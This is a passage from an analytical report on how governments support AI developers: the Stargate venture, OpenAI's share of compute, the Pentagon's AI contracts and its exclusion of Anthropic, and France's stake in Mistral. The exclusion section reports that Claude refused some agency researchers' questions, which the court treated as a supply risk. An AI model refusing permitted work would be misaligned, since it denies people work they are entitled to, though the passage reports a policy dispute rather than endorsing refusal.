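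The Chinese estimates come from ordinary manufacturing and apply less well to AI developers. They measure productivity, which can rise whether an industry gains or loses firms. They also come mainly from industries in which, according to Aghion and colleagues, China's home market was large enough for many producers to reach an efficient size. Their paper leaves industries with large economies of scale to future research.

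That case matters for frontier training, where a subsidy below a certain size achieves nothing. In the worked example, 15 is enough to bring in one firm, but dividing it among three potential entrants gives each only 5. Even if just one of them tried to enter, it would have 41 to cover a cost of 50, so none does. Spreading money widely probably makes more sense for companies that fine-tune models or build applications, because their fixed costs are much lower.

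The case for supporting young firms is also hard to apply to AI. Young firms in Chinese manufacturing were usually challengers, but Anthropic, founded in 2021, was among the leading AI developers throughout 2026. A rule that favored young AI companies could therefore send money to companies that already lead.

The finding that competition among supported firms raises productivity may also hold when the competition comes from abroad. Aghion and colleagues note that South Korea, whose home market was small, made the firms it supported compete in world markets. A country with room for only one AI developer could do the same by tying its support to the developer's foreign sales or to how well its models perform against foreign ones.

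Scarce chips could break the rule that support for a laggard adds or replaces a firm. A manufacturer can usually buy more steel without much effect on the price of steel. But according to Akimitsu, a single company does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging, a late stage of chip production, that current AI chips require. If the supply of chips cannot grow quickly, a subsidized newcomer bids them away from other developers and raises the price for everyone. In the example, three unsubsidized firms can bear a fixed cost of at most 56.25. If the newcomer's purchases pushed the cost above that, two of the original three firms would have to leave, and the subsidy would reduce the number of developers from three to two instead of adding one.

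## The Stargate joint venture

Stargate is the most prominent American case of a government backing a developer that was already ahead. On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump presented the project at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the cloud company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The project was a new company that would build data centers in the United States for OpenAI.

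According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years and to begin deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and Son was chairman. The first shareholders were to be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund of the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer Arm joined as technology partners.

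Press reports said SoftBank and OpenAI would contribute $19 billion each, which would have left $62 billion of the first $100 billion to come from Oracle, MGX and lenders. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that SoftBank would be responsible for raising the debt. The US government was not a funder, and the only state money in the original plan came from a foreign government through MGX.

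### What the government supplied

OpenAI first received the president's endorsement, whose value is hard to estimate. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) suggests that OpenAI chose to announce the venture on the second day of the new administration to benefit from the political publicity. If so, the company already had a plan and sought a sponsor for it, rather than the government deciding that the country needed such a plan.

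Gerut (2025) reported in *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* that Trump also promised executive orders to ensure that the new data centers would have enough energy. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, had little need of them because the data center company Crusoe was already building there. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Crusoe applied for a permit for a 360-megawatt power plant at the site five months before the announcement and received approval six days after it. Crusoe had also ordered its first ten turbines in December 2024, before Trump took office.

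The clearest federal contribution came more than a year later, in Ohio. In March 2026 the Department of Energy announced a 10-gigawatt data center at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, with up to 10 gigawatts of new power generation. Associated Press' *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026) reported that the plant was on a list of 16 federal sites where the department could invite technology companies to build. The list was therefore meant for the whole industry. The department's partner in Ohio was SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, and OpenAI became the tenant five months later.

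The department described the funding as private. MeriTalk's *DOE, Commerce Launch Public-Private Partnership for AI Data Center Energy Buildout* lists $33.3 billion of Japanese investment for gas-fired generation and $4.2 billion from SB Energy for transmission lines, which it is building with the utility AEP Ohio. The $33.3 billion is only loosely private, since it comes under a trade and investment agreement between two governments. The US government spends nothing, but it has helped to find capital for a power plant that will serve OpenAI.

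The Japanese investment is large for industrial policy but small relative to the project's cost. Epoch AI puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion, so 8 gigawatts would cost about $300 billion, roughly nine times the Japanese investment. The benefit to OpenAI is smaller still, because the company has promised that the project will pay its own energy costs. OpenAI gains a power supply that might otherwise have come later or on worse terms.

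The largest financial guarantee for the Ohio campus comes from Nvidia, which is backing the credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts and buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. If OpenAI abandons the lease, no other tenant appears and SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia will reportedly cover any loss in value up to $105 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Governments often give such guarantees to companies they favor, but Nvidia has a commercial reason to give this one because the campus will use only its chips.

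The OECD's database of national AI policies has an entry for *The Stargate Project* (2026). Stargate belongs there as a case of sponsorship, but almost none of its $500 billion is American public spending.

### From one company to many contracts

In February 2026 the technology publication The Information reported, citing three people involved, that the company announced at the White House had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had argued over who would be responsible for what. All three declined to comment.

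OpenAI then tried to build its own data centers, but lenders would not finance billion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. Their refusal is probably the best available evidence of the endorsement's value, because OpenAI could have built the data centers itself if the president's public support had persuaded banks that the company was a safe borrower.

OpenAI returned to making deals with its partners one at a time. In July 2025 it and Oracle announced a deal for 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity, under which they share the cost of delays and overruns as well as any savings. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI will pay Oracle $30 billion a year.

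OpenAI and SoftBank settled on an arrangement in which SB Energy develops and owns the site, while OpenAI signs a long lease and controls the design. In January 2026, OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, and OpenAI leased a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Milam County, Texas (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also bought capacity from Amazon and from Google, its direct competitor, and made deals with the chip companies AMD and Cerebras.

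The Stargate name outlasted the original company. By September 2025, OpenAI (2025) was calling Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) described it as a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans. A claim about "Stargate" in 2026 is therefore usually about OpenAI's contracts with other companies, some of which had no part in the original venture.

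### Capacity under contract and in operation

A data center's size is usually measured by the electric power it can draw. Total facility power includes cooling, so it is higher than IT power, which covers only the computing equipment. Companies don't always state which one they mean.

| Date | Capacity | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.9 GW | Running, across all of OpenAI's suppliers |
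| April 2026 | 0.6 GW | Running at the seven US Stargate sites |
| April 2026 | Over 9 GW | Planned for those seven sites, including the 0.6 GW |
| April 2026 | 10 GW | OpenAI's US contracts, including some with other suppliers |
| August 2026 | About 8 GW of IT power | The additional lease in Ohio |

The first figure comes from OpenAI's disclosures, collected in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The site figures come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), which used satellite images and company announcements. All of the running capacity at the Stargate sites was in Abilene, where four of eight buildings were operating. Five other sites were under construction or had foundations in place. At Lordstown, Ohio, land had been cleared but no large data center was visible.

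In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had passed 10 gigawatts, ahead of its 2029 target. In September 2025, however, it had expected to secure the full 10 gigawatts by the end of that year. It missed that date by about four months and reached 10 gigawatts partly with 2 gigawatts from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

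In both cases "secured" means that OpenAI had signed contracts. With the Ohio lease, it had about 18 gigawatts under contract in August 2026, if the two figures don't overlap, which is more than nine times what it had running at the end of 2025. The Ohio development still depends on permits, environmental reviews, infrastructure and financing, and OpenAI pays only for completed capacity (OpenAI, 2026). The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028, and construction will run until 2032. In July, Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* that another campus, in Georgia, would add 3.2 gigawatts at a cost of $30 billion.

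OpenAI and Oracle have already dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site from 1.2 gigawatts to around 2. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* cites reports of financing problems, delays in getting power, and revised demand forecasts. OpenAI said it preferred to put the capacity elsewhere. The company also paused a project in Britain because of high energy prices and dropped a site in Norway.

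Most of the sites were still a long way from completion in late 2026. Abilene was due to reach its full 1.2 gigawatts in the third quarter. SB Energy was due to hand over the first building in Milam County by October, after which the tenant would still have to install and test the chips. The largest of the seven sites, in New Mexico, was still under construction in mid-September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, with completion projected for the end of 2028.

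The November 2026 midterm elections made the later sites less certain. Democrats who had promised to pause new data center permits won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio, and 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers went against the industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centres*. Those three states hold more than 40 percent of planned American data center capacity. Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom* reported that senior leaders at OpenAI discussed whether to lower their expectations for 2027. Within days, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the expansion would go ahead, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. A president's endorsement helps less where governors and towns can block construction.

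### OpenAI's share of frontier compute

If Stargate concentrated frontier compute, OpenAI should have a much larger share than its rivals. Epoch AI's compute estimates for December 2025 are the most recent that cover the five largest American developers. The table gives them in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
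| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% |
| Meta | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10% |

OpenAI probably had the most compute, but its interval overlaps so much with Google DeepMind's that the order could easily be the reverse. With the other developers at their medians, OpenAI's share ranges from 22 to 33 percent across its interval. The effective number of developers among these five is 4.5, close to the maximum of 5. The estimates omit Chinese developers, so OpenAI's share of all frontier compute was a little lower.

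OpenAI's share of all AI compute was much lower. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. By that estimate, OpenAI had about 11 percent and the five developers together had about 38 percent. The rest served other companies' models, advertising, recommendation systems and many smaller users.

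Microsoft and Amazon are not in the table because they matter here as owners of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total and nearly three times what OpenAI used. Google's AI laboratory gets only part of that, but the parent company could give it more without building anything.

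Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use, and has become more concentrated over time. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Stargate contributes to this trend, since Oracle will own the hardware at five of the seven sites and SoftBank at the other two. A chip owner can in principle raise the rent or find another tenant when a contract ends, so a developer's lead is less secure if it rents its compute than if it owns it.

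Epoch AI calculates that the seven Stargate sites could eventually power about 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. This comparison exaggerates OpenAI's dominance because it sets a plan for 2029 against sales through 2025, and OpenAI's rivals will also expand in those four years.

SpaceXAI, last in the table, had the boldest plans of the five by November 2026. Its parent company, SpaceX, had about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity, and Elon Musk said he was "highly confident" that it could build another 10 in 2027. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* thought this was possible if everything went well. Musk's target deserves the same caution as OpenAI's contracts. SpaceX also rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, but 3 gigawatts is still more than OpenAI had running eleven months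 earlier.

OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its running capacity also tripled, as it did in each of the two previous years, it would end the year with nearly 6 gigawatts. Delays at the new sites could easily make this extrapolation too high.

### What would have been built anyway

The Abilene site would almost certainly exist without the White House event. Construction began in the second quarter of 2024, and Ellison said at the announcement that ten data centers were already under construction in Texas. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project* identified Oracle's existing Abilene project as probably the first Stargate site. OpenAI later trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, the only Stargate site known to have contributed to a frontier model and the one that owes least to the federal government.

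OpenAI's growth doesn't show a clear effect either. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold in the year before the announcement, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024, and about 4.5-fold in the year after, to 1.74 million. The difference is small given the uncertainty in the estimates. This comparison can't rule out a later effect, because a large data center takes two years or more to build and most of the capacity in use in 2025 came from decisions companies made before the announcement.

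The sites begun after January 2025 are harder to judge. At least three of the seven will use their own gas plants to avoid the long wait for a grid connection. This is a costly way around a problem that federal help was supposed to solve, which suggests the help was not enough. But state and local officials may have approved sites more readily because the president had praised the project, which drew more than 300 site proposals from over 30 states. Some of that interest was surely in the jobs and tax revenue expected from any large data center, and nobody has measured how much the president's praise added.

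Ohio is the strongest case for the government having made a difference. A developer could not easily find a site on its own with a federal landlord, an existing water system and $33.3 billion for power generation. SB Energy could still have looked for private land elsewhere, and part of the campus is on private land. If the campus opens on schedule, it will begin adding to OpenAI's capacity in 2028.

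### Rivals at home

None of the other four developers in the table gave up after the announcement. Anthropic has told investors that it could spend up to $895.4 billion on computing power in the coming years, far more than the original plan for Stargate. Meta is building large data centers in Texas and Ohio, and Google announced a $17 billion investment in Wyoming two days after the midterms. Demand for AI models was growing faster than the supply of compute, which gave these companies a reason to build regardless of Stargate. Epoch AI gives this reason for Anthropic's expansion.

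When OpenAI declined to expand in Abilene, Microsoft took on 900 megawatts at a neighboring site with the same builder. OpenAI's payments to Google Cloud bring revenue to the parent company of a direct competitor. These deals make it harder for one developer to shut out the others, because much of the infrastructure can serve any developer that pays.

Stargate could still plausibly hurt rivals by adding to demand for scarce equipment. Manufacturers of the most efficient gas turbines quote waiting times of up to seven years and have been reluctant to expand production. Crusoe instead bought 29 smaller turbines derived from jet engines, and each large order lengthens the wait for the next buyer. But SpaceX also obtained turbines, 89 of them at one site, and the state of Mississippi helped by allowing it to temporarily run more of them than emissions rules will permit in the long term. Access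 to power seems to depend at least as much on arrangements with individual states as on White House sponsorship.

The backlash of November 2026 might limit competition more than the endorsement did. Many approved projects will continue, while new ones may face a pause, which favors developers whose sites are already under construction. OpenAI has several such sites in Texas. Anthropic warned investors in October that moratoriums could delay or prevent construction of facilities it needs. OpenAI is also exposed, because its two largest new projects, in Ohio and Georgia, are not close to opening.

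## Government as a customer

A government can favor an AI developer as effectively by buying from it as by giving it a grant, and a purchase is easier to defend politically because the government gets something for its money. The United States is the most useful example because its federal government bought from four leading developers at once and then excluded one of them from defense work.

### How purchases favor a few suppliers

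A contract that commits the buyer to a minimum gives the supplier revenue it can plan around when hiring staff and borrowing money. But many federal contracts set only a ceiling on what an agency may spend, and the supplier earns nothing until the agency places orders.

Before an agency uses a cloud service, the supplier normally has to pass a security review. Civilian agencies use FedRAMP, and the military has stricter levels for sensitive and classified data. The review has commonly taken a year or more and cost over a million dollars. That is a much heavier burden for a startup, which has to pay before making a sale, than for a frontier developer, for which the sum is trivial. Early approval also gives a supplier a head start. Anthropic described itself as the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks, where it had worked since June 2024. A small developer can sometimes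 avoid the wait by selling through a platform that already has approval.

Agencies then build the model into their own systems. The Defense Department has put AI models inside Advana, its main data analysis platform, and the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to analyze intelligence. Staff write instructions, tests and procedures that suit one model, and would have to redo much of this work for another. Suppose changing models costs an agency $5 million and would save it $2 million a year. The agency should change only if it expects to keep the new model for more than two and a half years. First place on the benchmarks has sometimes changed within weeks, so an agency might sensibly wait for its current supplier to catch up.

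A government contract can also reassure private buyers, who may take it as evidence that the supplier passed demanding checks. When xAI announced its defense contract, it also announced that its products were available to purchase, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). It is hard to say how many private sales such an endorsement brings, but the effect of losing one is easier to study because Anthropic lost its own in 2026.

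### The defense awards and the one-dollar agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The contracts gave the four companies an advantage over other developers but, because the ceilings were equal, not over each other.

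The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, signed agreements with the same four companies in August and September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products for $1 per agency for a year. Google charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months.

At these prices the developers were subsidizing the government. They presumably hoped that agencies would get used to their products and pay ordinary prices later, as the established developer does in Xu and colleagues' model. A small rival can't undercut a price of one dollar, and it may not be able to afford to serve thousands of officials for free. The agreements could therefore keep newcomers out even though they brought the four suppliers almost no revenue. Whether they do depends on the renewal prices and how hard it is for agencies to switch suppliers.

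### A contract ceiling and a developer's revenue

According to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025), the awards ran for two years, so each was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Dividing that yearly ceiling by the supplier's annualized revenue (revenue over a short period scaled up to a full year) shows how much the award could matter to the supplier.

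Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

| Period | Annualized revenue | $100 million a year as a share | All $200 million in one year as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | 4.3% | 8.6% |
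| First half of 2026 | $32.6 billion | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $67.8 billion | 0.15% | 0.3% |

In 2025 the contract was worth having, but Anthropic could have survived without it. By late 2026 it was negligible, because the full $200 million would have paid for less than two days of the company's compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. The government would have had to spend about $6.8 billion a year with Anthropic to supply a tenth of its revenue at that point.

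As with equity stakes, the same money helps a challenger more than a leading developer. A developer with revenue of $100 million a year could double it with one such contract if the agency spent up to the ceiling. Ordinary procurement can therefore keep a challenger in business much more easily than it can determine which leading developers survive.

### The exclusion of Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models, but Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a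 finding that lets the department exclude a supplier's products from its contracts.

The department announced an agreement with OpenAI at almost the same time. Anthropic later said all three announcements came within hours of each other. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The two companies' stated limits were therefore closer than the outcome suggests, and much of the dispute was about who would have the final say over use.

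Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3 under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | August 27: designation invalid | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |
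| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Exclusion in force |

The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded instead that the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had no connection to its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

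The Washington majority also held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence behind the decision. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths, and the majority found that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

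The government's evidence had weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and that the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, almost any AI developer could be a supply-chain risk, since every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* similarly says that the government may now be able to use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

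Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample on which to base a prediction, and full-court rehearings are rare.

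### What the exclusion cost

The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarizes the damage estimates that Anthropic's executives gave in court filings in March. The head of public-sector sales expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected defense contracts. He also said more than $500 million in expected public-sector revenue could shrink or disappear if defense contractors cut ties. These sums are about 0.2 and 0.7 percent of the company's annualized third-quarter revenue.

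Some of the losses came from customers outside the Defense Department. One partner switched from Claude to a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, and Anthropic lost more than $100 million in revenue it had hoped for. A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, and the dispute disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, thought total lost revenue in 2026 could reach "multiple billions of dollars".

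The executives were asking a court for urgent help and had an incentive to stress the harm. Anthropic's later results suggest that most private buyers did not stay away for long. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. Rao had also warned that the government's actions would make it more expensive to raise money. On November 19, with the exclusion still in force, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The company might have grown faster without the dispute, and it still says it lost billions of dollars in business.

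Hegseth's first statement posed a much larger threat. He wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*, which quoted one expert calling such a ban "a death blow". Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google, which both do business with the military. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came through its cloud providers. That is about $16 billion, or 80 times the ceiling of its 2025 contract.

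Fortune (2026) reported that most legal experts said the law didn't support such a broad ban, and Anthropic said the formal designation covered only work on defense contracts. But if the broad version had taken effect, it could have removed a leading developer from the frontier. The government's influence as a buyer therefore depends less on how much it spends with a developer than on what it can require of its other suppliers.

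### Second sourcing

Second sourcing means paying to keep at least two suppliers of the same product. In the 1980s the US Air Force split its orders for fighter engines between Pratt & Whitney and General Electric, so that each had to compete for a larger share and a fault in one engine would not ground every aircraft. Private buyers do the same. When IBM wanted a second manufacturer for the Intel processors in its personal computers, Intel licensed the design to AMD.

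A second source costs money because the buyer pays for two sets of testing and integration and places smaller orders with each supplier. Let K be this extra cost per year, p the yearly chance of losing the only supplier, and L the damage if that happens. A second source is worth having for security alone if

p × L > K

If keeping a second supplier costs $10 million a year and suddenly losing the first would cost $200 million, the buyer should pay for the second when the yearly chance of that loss is above 5 percent. The Defense Department dropped one of its four AI suppliers less than eight months after awarding the contracts. A second supplier also adds price competition, a benefit not included in this calculation.

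Having several vendors also gives the buyer more power over each of them. The department could exclude Anthropic more easily because OpenAI, Google and xAI already had contracts. It still gave itself until September 30, nearly seven months after the formal determination, to stop using Anthropic's products. Switching was evidently slow, but not slow enough to force the department to accept Anthropic's terms. A developer with no close competitor would have had more power to insist on its restrictions.

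Second sourcing doesn't help if all suppliers refuse the same thing. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that governments will turn to open-weight models, which no vendor can withdraw. A government that held the weights would no longer depend on a supplier's policies, but the model might still refuse requests because of how its developer trained it. The government would then have to retrain the model, and might also have to accept a weaker one. Grogan also argued in March that developers of large general-purpose models were losing their commercial value to cheap open alternatives. Anthropic's revenue since then counts against that claim.

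### The precedent of defense consolidation

In the 1990s, the United States had 51 aerospace and defense prime contractors, the companies that contract directly with the government for major systems. It had 5 by the time of the Defense Department's 2022 report *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base*. Over the same period, the number of tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 to 3, and the number of fixed-wing aircraft suppliers fell from 8 to 3.

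Most of these companies merged after the Cold War, when defense spending fell. At a dinner in 1993, Pentagon leaders told industry executives that the budget could no longer support all of them, and the government later reimbursed some of the costs of merging. In the rule n + 1 ≤ √(S/F), the market S shrank while the fixed cost F of developing a new weapon stayed high, so the number of firms fell. For years afterward, the Pentagon worried that the mergers it had encouraged had left too little competition.

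The precedent shows that a government can reduce the number of its suppliers without banning any of them, but it transfers poorly to frontier AI. The Pentagon was the main buyer of American weapons and controlled sales to others, while AI developers sell mostly to private customers in a growing market. Anthropic's revenue reached a record after it lost the Pentagon as a customer. Weapon systems also stay in service for decades, so a company that loses one competition may wait a generation for the next. AI developers replace their models several times a year, so a losing supplier gets another chance much sooner.

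The comparison works better for AI that only governments buy, such as models for classified networks, where accreditation is a large part of the fixed cost. If the Defense Department gave all its classified work to one developer, rivals might stop maintaining versions for classified use even as they thrived elsewhere. Paying a second supplier would make sense in that market, although it would hardly change the number of frontier developers.

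### Buy-European rules

Public buyers in the European Union generally can't reject an AI model or cloud service just because it is American. EU procurement law requires equal treatment of bidders, and an international agreement extends this to American companies for many contracts. A buyer can still set conditions on security, data protection or where a supplier stores its data. Governments have more freedom in defense purchases, so the French military's agreement with Mistral did not require a new European rule.

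In 2024 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to revise the procurement rules to allow a preference for European products in strategic sectors. The Commission's AI strategy of October 2025 encouraged public bodies to buy European AI, especially open-source models, but it is not binding. The Commission also planned a Cloud and AI Development Act that would cover public purchases of cloud services. The European Parliament and the member states must approve such laws, which usually takes more than a year, so a binding preference for European AI is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

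A preference for European models could matter more to Mistral than the Pentagon's contracts did to Anthropic, because Mistral is much smaller. But public bodies would have to accept models well behind the best, or pay for American ones under an exception. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether Multiverse Computing's Quasar, a Spanish model built on Chinese open weights, counts as European. A preference for European cloud companies would be easier to apply, but it would do less for European model developers, since a European data center can run an American or Chinese model.

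Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon could not happen in the same way in Europe. A 2009 directive on defense procurement lets European governments exclude a supplier on security grounds if they consider it too unreliable. But each government buys mainly for itself, so a developer excluded by one could still sell to the other 26, whereas Hegseth's decision covered all of the world's largest defense budget.

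## State shareholders: Mistral and the Chinese developers

France and China both support AI developers by buying new shares in them. That money stays in the company, whereas a government can stop ordering a developer's products. France has focused mostly on Mistral, while Chinese national and local bodies have invested in several competing developers.

### What a public stake does

Unlike a grant, a state shareholding gives the public a share in any rise in the company's value. Investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025, including the money they had just put in. A year later they valued it at €21.3 billion, including €3 billion of new money, so the older shares were worth €18.3 billion. An investor who put in €100 million in 2025 would by then have held shares worth about €156 million. An investor realizes that gain only by selling the shares, and a state that wants to keep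 the company French may never do so.

A 2 percent stake usually carries too few votes to outvote other shareholders, but a state can negotiate for more power than its percentage provides. In 2021 a Chinese state fund bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the Doubao models, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

A state shareholder also has money and reputation to lose if the company fails, so lenders may expect the state to rescue it and charge less interest. Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data center in 2026. If the expectation of a rescue lowered the rate on that debt by two percentage points, Mistral would save about $17 million a year. But a company that expects a rescue has less reason to control its costs, and it may keep training models after private owners would have given up.

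Finally, a state can use shares to block a foreign takeover. The usual instrument is a golden share, which carries a veto over certain decisions whatever its size. According to Lautier's *Macron, meilleur VRP de Mistral ?*, a French parliamentary report proposed one for Mistral in July 2026, but it remained a proposal. France doesn't strictly need one, because a foreign buyer must already get the economy ministry's approval to take control of a French company in a sensitive technology, including AI. Neither the law nor a golden share would do much to prevent a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection, in which Microsoft hired the staff without buying the shares.

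### The French state and Mistral, 2023 to 2025

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, joined Mistral's first funding round of €105 million that June. The bank's deputy chief executive recalled that it was already thinking about sovereignty in AI, and that the founders were among a few hundred proven experts in the world. His account comes from a Politico investigation, which 24 Chasa published in Bulgarian as *Макрон издигна водещият европейки конкурент на OpenAI*.

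Private backers were at least as important at the start. The telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel and two founders of the insurance company Alan brought the three researchers together. They also recruited Cédric O, a former digital minister and early supporter of President Emmanuel Macron, to handle relations with the state. Mensch, O and Philippe Aghion all sat on the commission that advised the prime minister on AI strategy. Aghion's study of Chinese manufacturers had found that support works better when governments spread it across firms.

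By early 2025 Mistral had few European rivals. Fortune (2025) wrote that several European startups could plausibly have competed with OpenAI and Google a year earlier, but that well-financed ones in Germany and Britain had since struggled or stopped making major models. French support is not to blame for this. When the German developer Aleph Alpha moved away from building its own models, its chief executive said that just having a European language model was not a sufficient business.

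Macron's most direct help came in June 2025, when Mistral and Nvidia announced Mistral Compute, a cloud platform running on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the audience in Paris that when he said Mistral needed the backing of the largest French companies, Macron asked which ones and offered to call them. BNP Paribas, Orange, the railway company SNCF and the defense company Thales then declared their interest. The French state owns SNCF outright and is a large shareholder in Orange and Thales, so Macron had some influence over three of the four. He also publicly urged French and European companies to use the platform, according to Computer Weekly's *France is committed to AI, says president Macron*.

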